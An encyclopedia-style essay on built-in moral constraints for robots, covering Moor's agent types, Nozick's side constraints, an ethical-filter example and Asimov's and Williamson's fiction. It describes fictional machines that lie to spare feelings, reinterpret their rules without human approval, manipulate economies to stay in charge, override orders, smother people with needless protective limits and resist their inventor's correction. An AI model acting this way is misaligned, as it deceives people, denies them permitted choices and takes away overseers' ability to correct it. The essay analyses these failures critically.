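# Built-in moral constraints in robots

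## What it means to build a moral constraint into a robot

A built-in moral constraint is a limit on a robot's actions that designers fix in the robot itself and that its task goals may not override. Proponents hope to make robots trustworthy by blocking wrong actions before they happen. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which people often regard as an ideal set of rules, according to *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011). Engineers have since proposed constraints for real machines, including Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots. The main alternative is human supervision, in which a person approves a robot's actions beforehand or watches them and can stop them.

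Work on built-in moral constraints belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines whose own choices respect moral requirements. One question in this field is how close a robot may drive to a patient when nobody is steering it. Machine ethics differs from the ethics of technology in the ordinary sense, which concerns what people may do with machines, such as whether a hospital may replace its porters with robots.

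### Moor's classification

People call a robot ethical in several senses. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted them in a widely cited 2006 paper and again in two later articles. His weakest sense covers any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor counts even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. His three stronger senses matter more for built-in constraints.

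An implicit ethical agent is safe because of how its makers designed it. Moor's examples are aircraft with devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another plane, and cash machines, which check that the money is available and often cap what a customer can withdraw in a day. A cash machine has what Moor calls "designed reflexes", which are enough for the situations its makers had in mind, but nothing inside it represents the wrongness of theft. A delivery robot with padded sides and a motor too weak to break a bone would also be an implicit ethical agent.

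An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to many kinds of situation. It can identify the ethically relevant information and find a reasonable resolution when two principles conflict. Moor knew of such machines only in fiction, such as Asimov's robots. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations too, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents because full agents were too ambitious a target for the time being and implicit agents were not ambitious enough.

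Most proposals centre on an ethical filter, a component that checks each proposed action against a constraint set, the stored list of prohibitions and obligations, and blocks any action that breaks one. A robot with a filter falls between an implicit and an explicit agent. It does more than a cash machine because it uses explicitly written rules, but less than Moor asks of an explicit agent because a plain filter cannot settle a conflict between two of its own rules. Moor (2007) allowed for such cases in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, where he wrote that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

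Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, disputes Moor's scale, arguing that its weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. If that is right, a robot with a filter is a piece of safety equipment, and only its makers and users act well or badly. The objection matters for assigning blame, but much less for the safety of a patient in the robot's path, which depends on what the filter blocks.

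Someone who builds a moral constraint into a robot wants a guarantee that certain things will never happen. Moor's proposed tests for ethical robots would support only a prediction that the robot will mostly do well. He would gather evidence as people do about a human decision-maker, by comparing the robot's decisions with human ones or, better, since humans often disagree, by asking the robot to justify its decisions. Enough good answers would establish its competence "inductively", in one area at a time.

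### Constraints and goals

A goal ranks actions from better to worse, while a constraint removes some of them from consideration. The classic statement of the difference is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick's book about the rights of persons and the limits of the state. A University at Buffalo reading guide highlights his two key phrases. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", the aim is to minimize violations of rights. Nozick instead treats rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done", which limit what each agent may do, whatever its goal.

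The two views require different actions in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B, who has provoked nobody. If the goal is to minimise killings, A should kill B. Under a side constraint, A must keep the constraint by not killing B, even though W will then break it three times.

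Critics find it paradoxical that, if killing is so bad, a constraint should forbid a killing that would reduce the total number of killings. Nozick answers that each person has a separate life, and one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. Using someone for the benefit of others is wrong because it fails to respect this, not because of the total of bad results. Even so, he left open whether constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) charges him with an illicit slide from "to some extent" to "entirely", because an argument that rights should resist some trade-offs does not show that they should resist all of them.

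An engineer can build a side constraint into a robot without accepting Nozick's reasons for such constraints. One practical reason to do so is that a fixed limit still holds when the robot badly misjudges harms and benefits. But side constraints are hard to defend in extreme cases, where keeping to one could lead to disaster, and a robot will apply the limit in those cases exactly as it does in ordinary ones.

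### The filter and the four conditions

In symbols, let A be the set of actions available to the robot, C the constraint set, and U(a) the usefulness of action a for the robot's task. The filter first forms the set of permitted actions:

P = {a in A : no constraint in C forbids a}

The robot then takes the action in P with the highest U(a). C is a set of constraints because the robot removes forbidden actions before ranking the rest, so it cannot choose a forbidden action, however useful that action would be.

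Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to the far end of a floor. It can cut through a ward crowded with patients, which takes 2 minutes, go round by a corridor, which takes 4, or wait. Usefulness here is speed of delivery. One rule in C forbids the robot to pass within a metre of a patient, so the filter removes the route through the ward. The corridor is more useful than waiting, so the robot takes it.

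A designer could have written the same concern as a goal, by adding a penalty of, say, 5 minutes to any route that passes close to patients. The 2-minute ward route would then count as 7 minutes against 4 for the corridor, so the robot would still take the corridor, as it does under the constraint. But if a queue of trolleys stretched the corridor trip to 8 minutes, the robot with the penalty would drive through the ward, while the constraint would keep it out however long the corridor took.

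So far the filter does its job. Small changes to the story are enough to defeat it.

Suppose a patient is sitting low behind a linen cart in the corridor, and the robot's sensor misses her. The rule is sound and the filter applies it, but the filter relies on the robot's picture of the corridor, which doesn't include her. The robot therefore passes a few centimetres from her at full speed.

Now suppose the sensor works, but the corridor is closed and the medicine is urgent. A contains only going through the ward and waiting. The filter removes the ward, so the robot waits, and a patient at the far end goes without a drug she needs, even though every component worked to specification. This happens partly because waiting, which is harmless on most days, is harmful here, and partly because the rule considers only distance. A human porter would have walked slowly through the ward and asked people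 to make room, but the rule excludes that sensible option. It is also too narrow, since it protects patients but not a visitor on crutches.

Adding an obligation to deliver urgent medicine within ten minutes does not fix this. A filter treats an obligation as a ban on every action that leaves the duty undone. With the corridor closed, the old rule forbids entering the ward and the new one forbids waiting, so P is empty and the formula yields no action. Designers therefore have to choose in advance a fallback action for when the filter blocks everything, usually stopping or doing nothing. Here that means the robot waits, and the patient is no better off.

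In the last case, the corridor is open again, but deliveries have been running late, so a technician changes the one metre in the rule to ten centimetres. The ward route now passes the check, and at 2 minutes it is faster than the corridor. A remote-control mode that sends commands straight to the wheels would have the same effect without changing the rule. Moor gives a real example of a machine repurposed in this way, the "spam zombie", an ordinary computer that a virus has reconfigured to send junk mail to many victims.

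These failures yield four conditions that a built-in constraint must meet before it amounts to a guarantee:

- Right rules: the constraint set forbids the actions that are wrong and leaves the ones that are needed.
- Right facts: the robot's information about the situation, including what its actions will lead to, is accurate wherever a rule depends on it.
- A safe fallback: some acceptable action is always left to the robot, even when the filter blocks everything else.
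- A check that nobody can skip or alter: every action goes through the filter, and the rules in the filter are the ones its designers approved.

The list of conditions covers the ways a robot with a filter can do wrong. A wrong action may have bypassed the filter or been checked by a tampered version of it, which violates the last condition. It may have been the fallback action. Otherwise, the filter checked the action and allowed it, either because no rule forbade it or because the robot's information did not show that a rule did. Meeting one condition also does not make up for failing another, so perfect sensors do not help if a rule is bad.

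Moor called computers' lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, because computers work best in well-defined domains and poorly in open ones. He wrote this in 2007 and again in 2009, before large models that read text and images began to direct robots. A moral constraint still depends on the robot getting the facts right, though, because a rule about patients does not protect anyone the robot fails to recognise as a patient.

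### Why ethics stored as data appeals

If a robot's moral limits are in a list, separate from the software that steers and grips, people can review and edit them like any other document. A hospital's safety committee can read the list without reading code, and an auditor can compare it with hospital policy. When a rule turns out badly, the manufacturer can correct that one line without changing how the robot drives, then copy the new version to every robot of the same type. In discussing blame, Moor makes the related point that it may be hard to see how anyone could punish a robot, but a robot that is not a full ethical agent has no rights that would prevent people from repairing or reprogramming it.

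In a lecture called "How to Do Things with Principles", Nozick asked whether principles serve as a constraint on whim and self-interest. Humans need such a constraint because fear, fatigue and the prospect of gain distort their judgement, often without their noticing. A rule stored in a robot does not weaken with fatigue. Moor asks why engineers could not build robots to resist temptation, so that they would be more like angels than people are.

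Philosophers who defend principles for humans make a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes their worry about special pleading, in which people interpret their duties in their own favour while believing they are impartial. A principle that a person adopts well before a conflict of interest is harder to bend when the conflict comes. Critics reply that the cure for poor judgement is to look again, as hard as one can, at the case at hand. That advice may help a person, but it does little for a robot, which would look again with the same sensors and software and get much the same answer.

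Each of these advantages has a limit. A committee can read the rule "keep one metre from patients" without seeing the image-recognition software that determines whom the robot treats as a patient, so an audit of the list can test the rules without testing the factual judgements they depend on. Copying spreads mistaken rules as fast as corrected ones. Ease of correction also makes the fourth condition, protection from tampering, harder to meet, because if the manufacturer can fix a list in a minute, a technician with the right password can spoil it just as quickly. The protection has to allow authorised repairs, and somebody must guard that access.

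Freedom from temptation is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The filter's second step chooses the most useful action the rules allow. If usefulness means speed and the only rule is to stay at least one metre away from people, the robot will pass a patient at one metre and at full speed whenever that is the fastest permitted path. The robot has no bad motive, but by maximising usefulness within the rules it finds the gaps in them, much as a person looking for loopholes would.

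### Moral particularism and the minimum-standard reply

The main philosophical objection concerns the first condition. Moral particularists doubt that morality consists of principles that anyone could list. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* includes a definition from Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist: moral thought and judgement "in no way depends on a suitable provision of [moral principles]". If they are right, no finite list of rules would settle what is right for a robot to do in every case.

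Dancy's argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a fact that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason to make the remark, but it may lose all its force as a reason if the remark would also be offensive, and it may count for more than usual if the mood in the room is too sombre. Holism also applies to the delivery robot's rule. Coming close to a patient is normally a reason against a route, but if the patient has fallen and is reaching for the alarm button on the robot's side, coming close becomes a reason for it.

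A defender of principles can grant all of this and still hope that a longer list of principles would work. Perhaps only a limited number of facts can serve as reasons, and only a limited number of circumstances can cancel or strengthen them, in regular ways. The dispute is then about how reasons combine. This can be described as a function that takes all the reasons in a situation, with their directions, and returns a verdict of right or wrong. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that particularists must hold that nobody can express this function in finite terms. A constraint set is a finite expression, so if particularists are right, no version of C, however long, will match morality in every case. Berker thinks the particularist position is incoherent, because if there is no statable way in which reasons combine, it becomes unclear what "counting in favour" means.

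Philosophers have not settled whether a correct list of moral principles exists, and engineers cannot wait for them to do so. Proving that the list exists would not help engineers much, because the proof would not supply the list. The historical record favors the particularists on this point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout the history of the subject, and that none of their candidates has won wide agreement.

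Defenders of the filter reply, with good reason, that it needs only a short list of things a robot must never do, not the whole of ethics. The robot can choose among all other actions by how useful they are. The list need not explain why the forbidden actions are wrong. Moral philosophers separate standards, which explain what makes an action right, from guides, which people use to act well, and a rule can be a good guide without explaining what makes actions right. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice.

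Some of the literature on particularism supports the reply. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues against Dancy that certain principles are hard to see as anything but invariant, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Weak particularism, which Garrett Cullity defends in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, also accepts that some considerations always count the same way, while others count for an action in one case and against it in another. Designers could put only the fixed considerations in the filter.

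A reason can always count against an act without always forbidding it. A vet who gives an injection causes an animal some pain. The pain counts against the injection, as Crisp's principle requires, but the injection is still right. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, accepted this distinction. He thought certain types of conduct, such as acts of gratitude, always carry some obligation, but he saw no use in seeking exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do once every duty is considered. A filter has to allow or block each action, and invariant reasons of Crisp's kind are not enough to settle which.

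Some acts are probably wrong in every case. Philosophers' standard example is torturing babies for fun, but a delivery robot will never have that option in A. The rules that matter in its daily work concern distance, speed, noise and doors, and those rules have exceptions. A designer can write in the exceptions, such as one for urgent medicine, but then needs exceptions to the exceptions. The designer can instead add a general qualification to each rule. Richard Holton suggests reading a principle such as "lying is wrong" with an unstated clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one on the facts at hand. A thoughtful person can work with such a clause, but a filter would need judgement to establish when it holds, and the short list of rules was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

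The designer might also accept a crude rule that forbids too much, reasoning that a robot which sometimes refuses a harmless action is better than one which sometimes does a harmful one. This is sensible for many jobs, but it assumes that refusing does little harm. In the case of the closed corridor, refusing leaves a patient without her medicine. A minimum standard is therefore more convincing where stopping is safe, as it usually is for a machine that carries linen, than where people depend on the robot to act.

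## Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his science fiction. They first appeared together in March 1942, when Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, had a stranded engineer count them off on his fingers. Slightly reworded, they are:

- First Law: a robot may not injure a human being, and it may not let one come to harm by failing to act.
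- Second Law: a robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
- Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov began writing about robots in 1940, at the age of 20, because he was tired of plots in which a robot turns on its maker. He wanted "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers" (quoted in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke, 1993). He worked out the laws with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, and each credited the other. The First Law's clause about failing to act was a response to a satirical couplet by Arthur Hugh Clough, which says that people must not kill but need not try too hard to keep others alive. The stories also influenced engineers such as Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958 and traced his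 fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager.

### Laws in the structure of the brain

Asimov's robots have "positronic" brains, an invented technology that he never explained in detail. Gregory Powell, an engineer in "Runaround", says that the laws are "built most deeply" into the brain. They work there as potentials, something like voltages, which push the robot toward some actions and away from others. The English wording of the laws only describes this design, and unlike the hospital robot's filter, Asimov's robots do not consult a stored list of rules.

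Characters in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a collection of the early stories, make strong claims for the Three Laws. In "Robbie", a father tells his wife that their robot nursemaid cannot harm their daughter, because any fault serious enough to alter the First Law would stop the robot working before the law changed. He calls such harm "a mathematical impossibility", then adds that an engineer from the manufacturer overhauls the robot twice a year. In "Evidence", the manufacturer's "robopsychologist", Susan Calvin, says that nobody can build a positronic brain without the laws.

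If Calvin were right, the laws would be far harder to tamper with than a list, because anyone who wanted to remove one would have to invent a new kind of brain. A bad law would be hard to correct for the same reason. Clarke warns that a later society may be unable to change the robots it inherits if their values are scattered through the system instead of kept in one replaceable part. The stories are inconsistent with Calvin's claim, though, because the manufacturer varies the strength of the laws from model to model and in one story leaves out half of the First Law.

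### The deadlock in "Runaround"

"Runaround" takes place at a mining station on Mercury. Powell and his colleague Mike Donovan need selenium to repair the photocell banks that protect them from the sun, so Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and its radio signal shows that it has circled the pool four times in two hours.

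Powell works out the cause. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy toward the pool only weakly. Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law in this model. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks the iron that makes up most of a robot. As Speedy gets closer, the danger grows and the Third Law pushes Speedy away more strongly, until at a certain distance the push equals the pull of the Second Law.

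Some invented numbers show why Speedy stays at that distance. Let d be its distance from the pool in miles. Suppose the order pulls with a constant strength of 8, while the danger pushes back with a strength of 12 − 2d, which is 12 at the pool and fades to nothing six miles out. Within those six miles, the net pull toward the pool is:

8 − (12 − 2d) = 2d − 4

The two laws cancel out at two miles. Their combined effect makes Speedy advance when it is farther out and retreat when it is closer in. Neither law stops it moving sideways, so it runs in a circle. According to Powell, the conflict also puts half its brain out of order. Speedy ignores commands and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

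The engineers first try to drive Speedy home by increasing the danger. Two old robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy backs away from the gas. In the example, gas that adds 2 to the push at every distance moves the balance point out to three miles. But the gas drifts off and Speedy returns to its old circle. A firmer order from Donovan at the start would have worked better. If the order's pull is 13, it is stronger than the push even at the pool, so there is no balance point and the robot goes in.

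As a last resort, Powell walks out into the sun until he has gone too far to get back alive without Speedy, and calls for help. The First Law now outweighs the other two, and Speedy carries him to the shade. One of the old robots also tries to save him. To reassure a public nervous about robots, its makers had built it to move only with a human rider on its shoulders. It sets off without one and ignores Powell's order to stay away, so the First Law overrides two forms of human control. Powell's judgement is better than the robot's here, because he knows that it is too slow to save him.

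As worded, the laws are strictly ranked rather than weighted. Any order outranks any danger to the robot, so a robot that followed the wording would have gone straight to the pool, and perhaps corroded there. It could not have got stuck between the Second and Third Laws. But under a strict ranking, one offhand order could destroy a machine as expensive as a battleship, so a manufacturer has a good commercial reason to prefer weights. Under Nozick's distinction between constraints and goals, the Second and Third Laws are goals that Speedy trades off against each other, and only the First Law still works like a constraint.

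Giving the First Law strict priority also causes problems. Almost any action carries a small risk to somebody, so an absolute First Law would forbid nearly everything. Clarke points out that a useful robot has to judge how far it may breach the law to keep risk tolerable. Robbie, the robot nursemaid, for example, knocks the breath out of the little girl as he snatches her from the path of a tractor.

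"Runaround" mainly tests one of the four conditions for a guarantee, the need for a safe fallback. Speedy's circling is a fallback that nobody chose, and it would have killed both men within days. Clarke suggests that a robot should recognise a deadlock and choose arbitrarily among the alternatives, as some robots do in Asimov's later novels. That would have freed Speedy, but going back to the station would have been a better fallback, because Donovan could then have repeated the order more urgently. He could also have told Speedy that the men would die without the selenium, which it did not know. Speedy would then have gone through the gas, because the First Law forbids letting people come to harm.

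### Other stories as tests

The problem in "Liar!" (1941) is what counts as "harm". A robot called Herbie can read minds, so it knows which answers will hurt people's feelings, and it counts hurt feelings as harm. It therefore tells people what they want to hear, and falsely tells Calvin that the colleague she loves also loves her. When she finds out, she confronts Herbie with a question that will hurt people whether or not it answers, and its brain fails permanently. The story falls under the condition that the rules be right. If "harm" means only bodily injury, a robot may say anything, however cruel, but if it includes disappointment, a robot may not tell anyone an unwelcome truth. People can judge which truths are worth the hurt, but the First Law does not supply that judgement.

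"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about a change to the First Law. Robots at a research base keep rescuing staff from brief exposures to gamma rays, which are harmless to people but ruin positronic brains. Officials therefore obtain some robots that may not injure a human but need not prevent harm. Clarke explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight toward someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. Letting go would not yet have injured anyone, and the shortened law would allow the robot to do nothing afterwards. One of these robots hides among 62 identical-looking unmodified ones, and Calvin has to devise a series of tests to find it. This is a failure to protect the check from alteration, because the law was safe from outsiders but not from the customer and the manufacturer, who had a sensible reason to change it.

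In *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley accuses roboticists of leaving the words "to its knowledge" out of the First Law. A murderer can have one robot add poison to a glass of milk, without telling it what the substance is, and have another robot serve the milk. Neither robot knowingly harms anyone, so neither breaks the law. Baley also imagines a warship with a robot brain and no crew, which would destroy crewed ships because it assumed they were crewless too. In these cases, the law's protection depends on whether the robot has the right facts. Splitting up a task is an easy form of attack because the attacker does not have to tamper with anything. The same gap can cause accidents. In Clarke's example, a robot with no training in first aid moves an injured person and breaks his spine.

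"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) also concerns which rules are right. Giant computers called the Machines run the world economy, and Calvin concludes that they have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity. They will harm an individual only slightly, and only to save a greater number. The Machines allow small economic upsets that lead to their opponents losing their posts, because they have calculated that humanity needs the Machines in charge. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov made this idea the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to injure humanity or let humanity come to harm, and which takes priority over the other three. Both versions can go wrong, since the original First Law requires a robot to protect one person even if humanity perishes as a result, and the Zeroth Law lets it sacrifice anyone for humanity's sake.

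Applying the Zeroth Law also requires facts that nobody has. A roboticist in the novel objects that people can see an injury to a person, but nobody can point to humanity and see whether it has been harmed. Giskard, the first robot to act on the law, breaks down because it cannot be sure that it has done right. No human approves the new law. The robots reason that if people can change the laws by changing the definitions in them, robots might be able to do so too. Protecting the stored rules from tampering would not stop this, because the robots get around the First Law by reinterpreting it.

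### Calvin's case for a robot in office

In "Evidence" (1946), Stephen Byerley, a district attorney, is running for mayor when a rival claims he is a robot. Calvin explains that breaking one of the laws would prove Byerley human, but obeying them would not prove him a robot, because good people also protect others, respect proper authority and look after themselves. Byerley then hits a heckler in public and wins the election. Calvin later tells him that a robot would make the best public official. The laws would keep it from harming people, so it could not be a tyrant, and it would have no use for bribes. It would also step down after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had governed them.

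Isaac Asimov's story "Evidence" makes a clear case that a built-in guarantee is better than trust in people. Voters can judge a human candidate only by his record and promises, and power may change him, but a robot would be decent because its makers built it that way.

But officials have to do harm as part of their ordinary work. Calvin's director, Alfred Lanning, raises this objection about Byerley, who as a prosecutor sends people to prison or to their deaths. Calvin answers that Byerley only establishes the facts, while the judge, the jailer and the executioner do the rest. Her answer would excuse anyone who carried out a single step of a cruel policy, and it leaves out the First Law's ban on letting people come to harm.

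Calvin's better answer is that a prosecutor protects the greater number. She imagines a madman about to set fire to a house full of people. A robot would try to stop him without killing him, but it would kill him if it had to, and it would need psychotherapy afterwards. Calvin thus admits that the First Law does not make killing impossible. It guarantees only that a robot will not do harm unless it believes that this prevents a greater harm, and many human tyrants have claimed the same. A robot would at least be sincere, and its freedom from greed is a real advantage, but it could still be mistaken. Byerley himself objects that a robot's brain might not be up to the job, and Calvin replies that it would have advisers. However, a robot that relies on advisers can be no better informed than they are. In a later Asimov story that Clarke describes, "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), officials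 adjust a computer's data and calculations without telling one another, and its director ends up trusting his own judgement instead.

Voters would also be unable to check the guarantee. By Calvin's own argument, Byerley's good conduct does not prove that he has the laws. She also points out to him that the heckler he punched could have been another robot, so the punch does not prove that he lacks them. Whether he is safe depends on who built him and how, which he would have to hide. Calvin expects the robot to keep its nature secret because the truth would hurt people, and Herbie lied to her for the same reason.

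### The verdicts of Clarke, Anderson and Singer

Clarke treats the stories as thought experiments in design and concludes that they refute Asimov's original premise and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. He cites the vagueness of words like "harm" and "human", the risk of deadlock, and ways people could turn the laws against their purpose. Someone might force a robot to hurt a third person by threatening to kill himself if it refused, a hostile version of how Powell saved himself on Mercury. An intruder might get past a robot guard by ordering it to do nothing until it hears its name. Asimov never settled whether the laws still work in a robot that is waiting like this.

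Clarke also finds that the robots in the stories obey more laws than Asimov wrote down. They need one that forbids them to act unless the laws are in force, one that stops them from helping to build robots without the laws, and one that makes them do their jobs when nobody is giving orders. Robots that supervise other robots need several more. Each added law brings new terms to define and conflicts to settle. Clarke expects that any real attempt to write such laws would become a political process and end in "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

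Clarke's conclusion is too broad because he extends it from three very general laws for all-purpose robots to any rules for any robot. A rule that stops a factory arm whenever someone opens the gate of its cage avoids most of the difficulties he raises, because a switch can detect whether the gate is open and nobody has to define harm. Asimov's cases also cannot show how often laws like his would fail, since he chose them because something went wrong. They can still refute a claim of impossibility like the one in "Robbie", because one believable counterexample is enough, and the poisoned milk example requires no imaginary technology.

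The philosopher Tom Sorell doubts that the First Law is right even when a robot understands it perfectly. In *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (The Conversation, 2017), he considers robots that help elderly people live independently. An old man may reasonably prefer risking a fall on a steep walk to living under constant watch. If the injury he risks is minor, Sorell argues, everyone should respect that choice, including his robot and his family. But a robot that did so would break the First Law by letting him come to harm.

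In *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2007) bases her objection to the laws on Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Its hero, Andrew, is a thoughtful and creative robot who spends two centuries becoming more human. When two bullies order him to take himself apart, the Second Law requires him to obey, because it overrides the Third. In her later chapter, *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, Anderson argues that Asimov rejected his own laws in this story because he believed a robot like Andrew should not have to be a slave. She adds that such a machine could be more ethical than most people.

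That argument applies only to robots like Andrew, and nobody thinks that a hospital delivery robot is one. But Anderson argues that the laws are unsatisfactory whatever a robot's moral status. She follows Immanuel Kant, who held that people owe it to one another to treat animals decently, even if animals have no rights. She admits that the laws do not cover how people may treat robots, but on their own they suggest that any treatment is acceptable. She would begin with programs that advise people on ethical questions, so that nobody has to decide the machine's moral status. Her group's first such program advised health care workers and initially covered only one kind of case.

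The bullies also expose a practical weakness in the Second Law, which gives every human the same authority over a robot. Clarke sees something democratic in this, since a robot's owner has no more claim on it than anyone else. P. W. Singer, a strategist who writes about military robots (not the philosopher Peter Singer), sees a security problem, and in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009) he asks whether he would want Osama bin Laden to be able to order his robot about.

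Singer makes three complaints against the laws. First, they are a plot device, and even in the stories, robots that follow them go astray. Second, engineers cannot build the laws into robots. Singer quotes Rodney Brooks of iRobot, a company named after Asimov's book, who said this was why his robots do not follow them. Another roboticist, Daniel Wilson, complained that the laws are in English, which nobody knew how to program. Third, armed forces, which pay for much of the research, want the reverse of all three laws. They arm robots to kill people, do not want robots to obey just anyone, and send robots on dangerous missions because the machines are expendable.

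The complaint about English is now the most dated. Large models can process the laws as written, and Google DeepMind has tested a model with the Three Laws as its instructions. However, such a model may not reliably obey the laws, and it still has to determine what counts as harm. Singer's point about the military shows that some buyers do not want the First Law, but it does not show that the law would fail in a robot whose buyer wanted it. He thinks the ethics of the people who build and use robots matter more than any laws inside the machines. Robin Murphy and David Woods took a similar view that year, when they proposed alternative laws addressed largely to the people who deploy robots.

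### Asimov's defence of the laws

Asimov might have agreed with much of this criticism, because his plots depended on the laws failing. He wrote that the laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to provide the conflicts he needed for new stories, and that, to his relief, he could always find a new angle in their 61 words.

Asimov also defended the laws in earnest. In a 1981 essay he called them obvious and said they applied to every tool people use. A tool must be safe. It must do its job well, unless that would endanger the user. It must survive being used, unless its job or the user's safety requires it to break. Safety takes priority when a circuit breaker cuts the power to an electric drill to save the person holding it, or when a fuse melts to prevent a fire. When people asked whether real robots would ever follow the laws, Asimov said that rational people had no other way to deal with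 robots, though he acknowledged with regret that people are not always rational.

Asimov's laws are hard to fault as advice to designers. They describe what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent, which is safe by design. An engineer decides in advance how much current is too much, so a fuse needs no concept of harm. Asimov's robots have to make such decisions themselves, in situations their makers did not foresee, and they go wrong in the stories when they misjudge what harm is, who might suffer it or what will cause it. The safety record of ordinary tools is therefore little evidence that the laws would work in a robot.

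## Williamson's humanoids and other fictional restraints

Asimov's robots mostly go wrong because a law is vague, conflicts with another law or depends on a fact the robot doesn't know. The American writer Jack Williamson imagined robots with almost none of these problems. In his story "With Folded Hands", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published in July 1947, machines called humanoids follow a protective rule so thoroughly that they end human freedom. The SF Encyclopedia places the story in a period when the atom bomb had made writers suspicious of technology and more ambivalent about robots. Williamson returned to the humanoids in his 1949 novel *The Humanoids*.

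### A rule to protect everyone

The humanoids call their rule the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." The rule is on the sign of the shop they open in Two Rivers, a small town where the main character, Underhill, sells clumsier robots. The humanoids are small, black and identical, and a single brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all. One of them assures Underhill that they cannot injure anybody except to prevent a greater injury to someone else.

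The humanoids take over the town by being useful. Every household gets a free trial, and those who want to keep the service sign over their property in exchange. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank stops lending to Underhill when it sees how much money his competitors have. Soon humanoids are working at the bank, helping the police and assisting the judges who handle his bankruptcy.

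To protect people, the humanoids then take away the activities that their service has left. They plan to drive every car, because driving is dangerous. They fit Underhill's house with windows he cannot open, in case he falls out, and taps he cannot turn, in case he drowns himself. His wife, Aurora, loses her stove and her sewing needles, then her novels, which are about unhappy people, and finally her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Their son loses his football and skates. When Underhill suggests wooden blocks as a safe toy, a humanoid replies that wood is hard and can splinter, and offers plastic ones. Their daughter may still play the violin, but she gives it up because she will never play as well as the humanoid that teaches her.

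Most of these decisions respond to real dangers. Cars do kill people, and people do fall out of windows. The humanoids go wrong by considering an activity's risk but not its value to the person. A guardian who respected people's choices would at least let them go ahead when that value exceeded the expected harm. The humanoids intervene whenever there is any risk they can remove. Greater intelligence makes this worse, because a more intelligent machine notices smaller risks.

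Tangent Online's *Dimension X — "With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson*, a summary of a radio version, says the humanoids take their slogan "much too seriously", but this is true only of the last part, "guard men from harm". When Underhill orders a humanoid out of his house, it stays because his wife, Aurora, has accepted the trial. Another refuses to give him door knobs. The humanoids readily obey only orders that don't interfere with protecting people.

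Asimov's laws also put preventing harm above obedience. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* observes that the two sets of rules make the same basic points, although they lead to very different worlds. The difference comes more from the authors than from the rules. A robot that took the First Law's clause about inaction literally would also stop people from driving. The robots in "Little Lost Robot" already behave this way to a lesser degree when they carry out needless rescues.

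In Nozick's terms, the humanoids have a goal, preventing harm, and hardly any side constraints on how they pursue it. They use brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis on people who stay unhappy, until those people are content. A constraint against operating on people without their consent would have ruled out the surgery and forced the humanoids to tolerate some discontent. The surgery also destroys the evidence that the rule is bad, because patients who are asked about the humanoids only praise them.

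### Why the inventor cannot correct it

Underhill's elderly lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. Sledge explains how he came to do it in the text Moskowitz reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*. One of his discoveries in physics had led to a war that killed most life on Wing IV. Afterwards he tried to design robots that nobody could use for war or crime, but politicians and military adventurers wanted unrestricted ones so they could loot other planets. Sledge fled to an empty continent to finish his work.

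Older robots had separate brains, which left each one open to tampering. Sledge therefore put the humanoids' intelligence in one place, the Central, and made the Prime Directive the basis of its circuits. The Central defends itself against interference by any human, including Sledge. He believed he had created something "forever free from any possible choice of evil".

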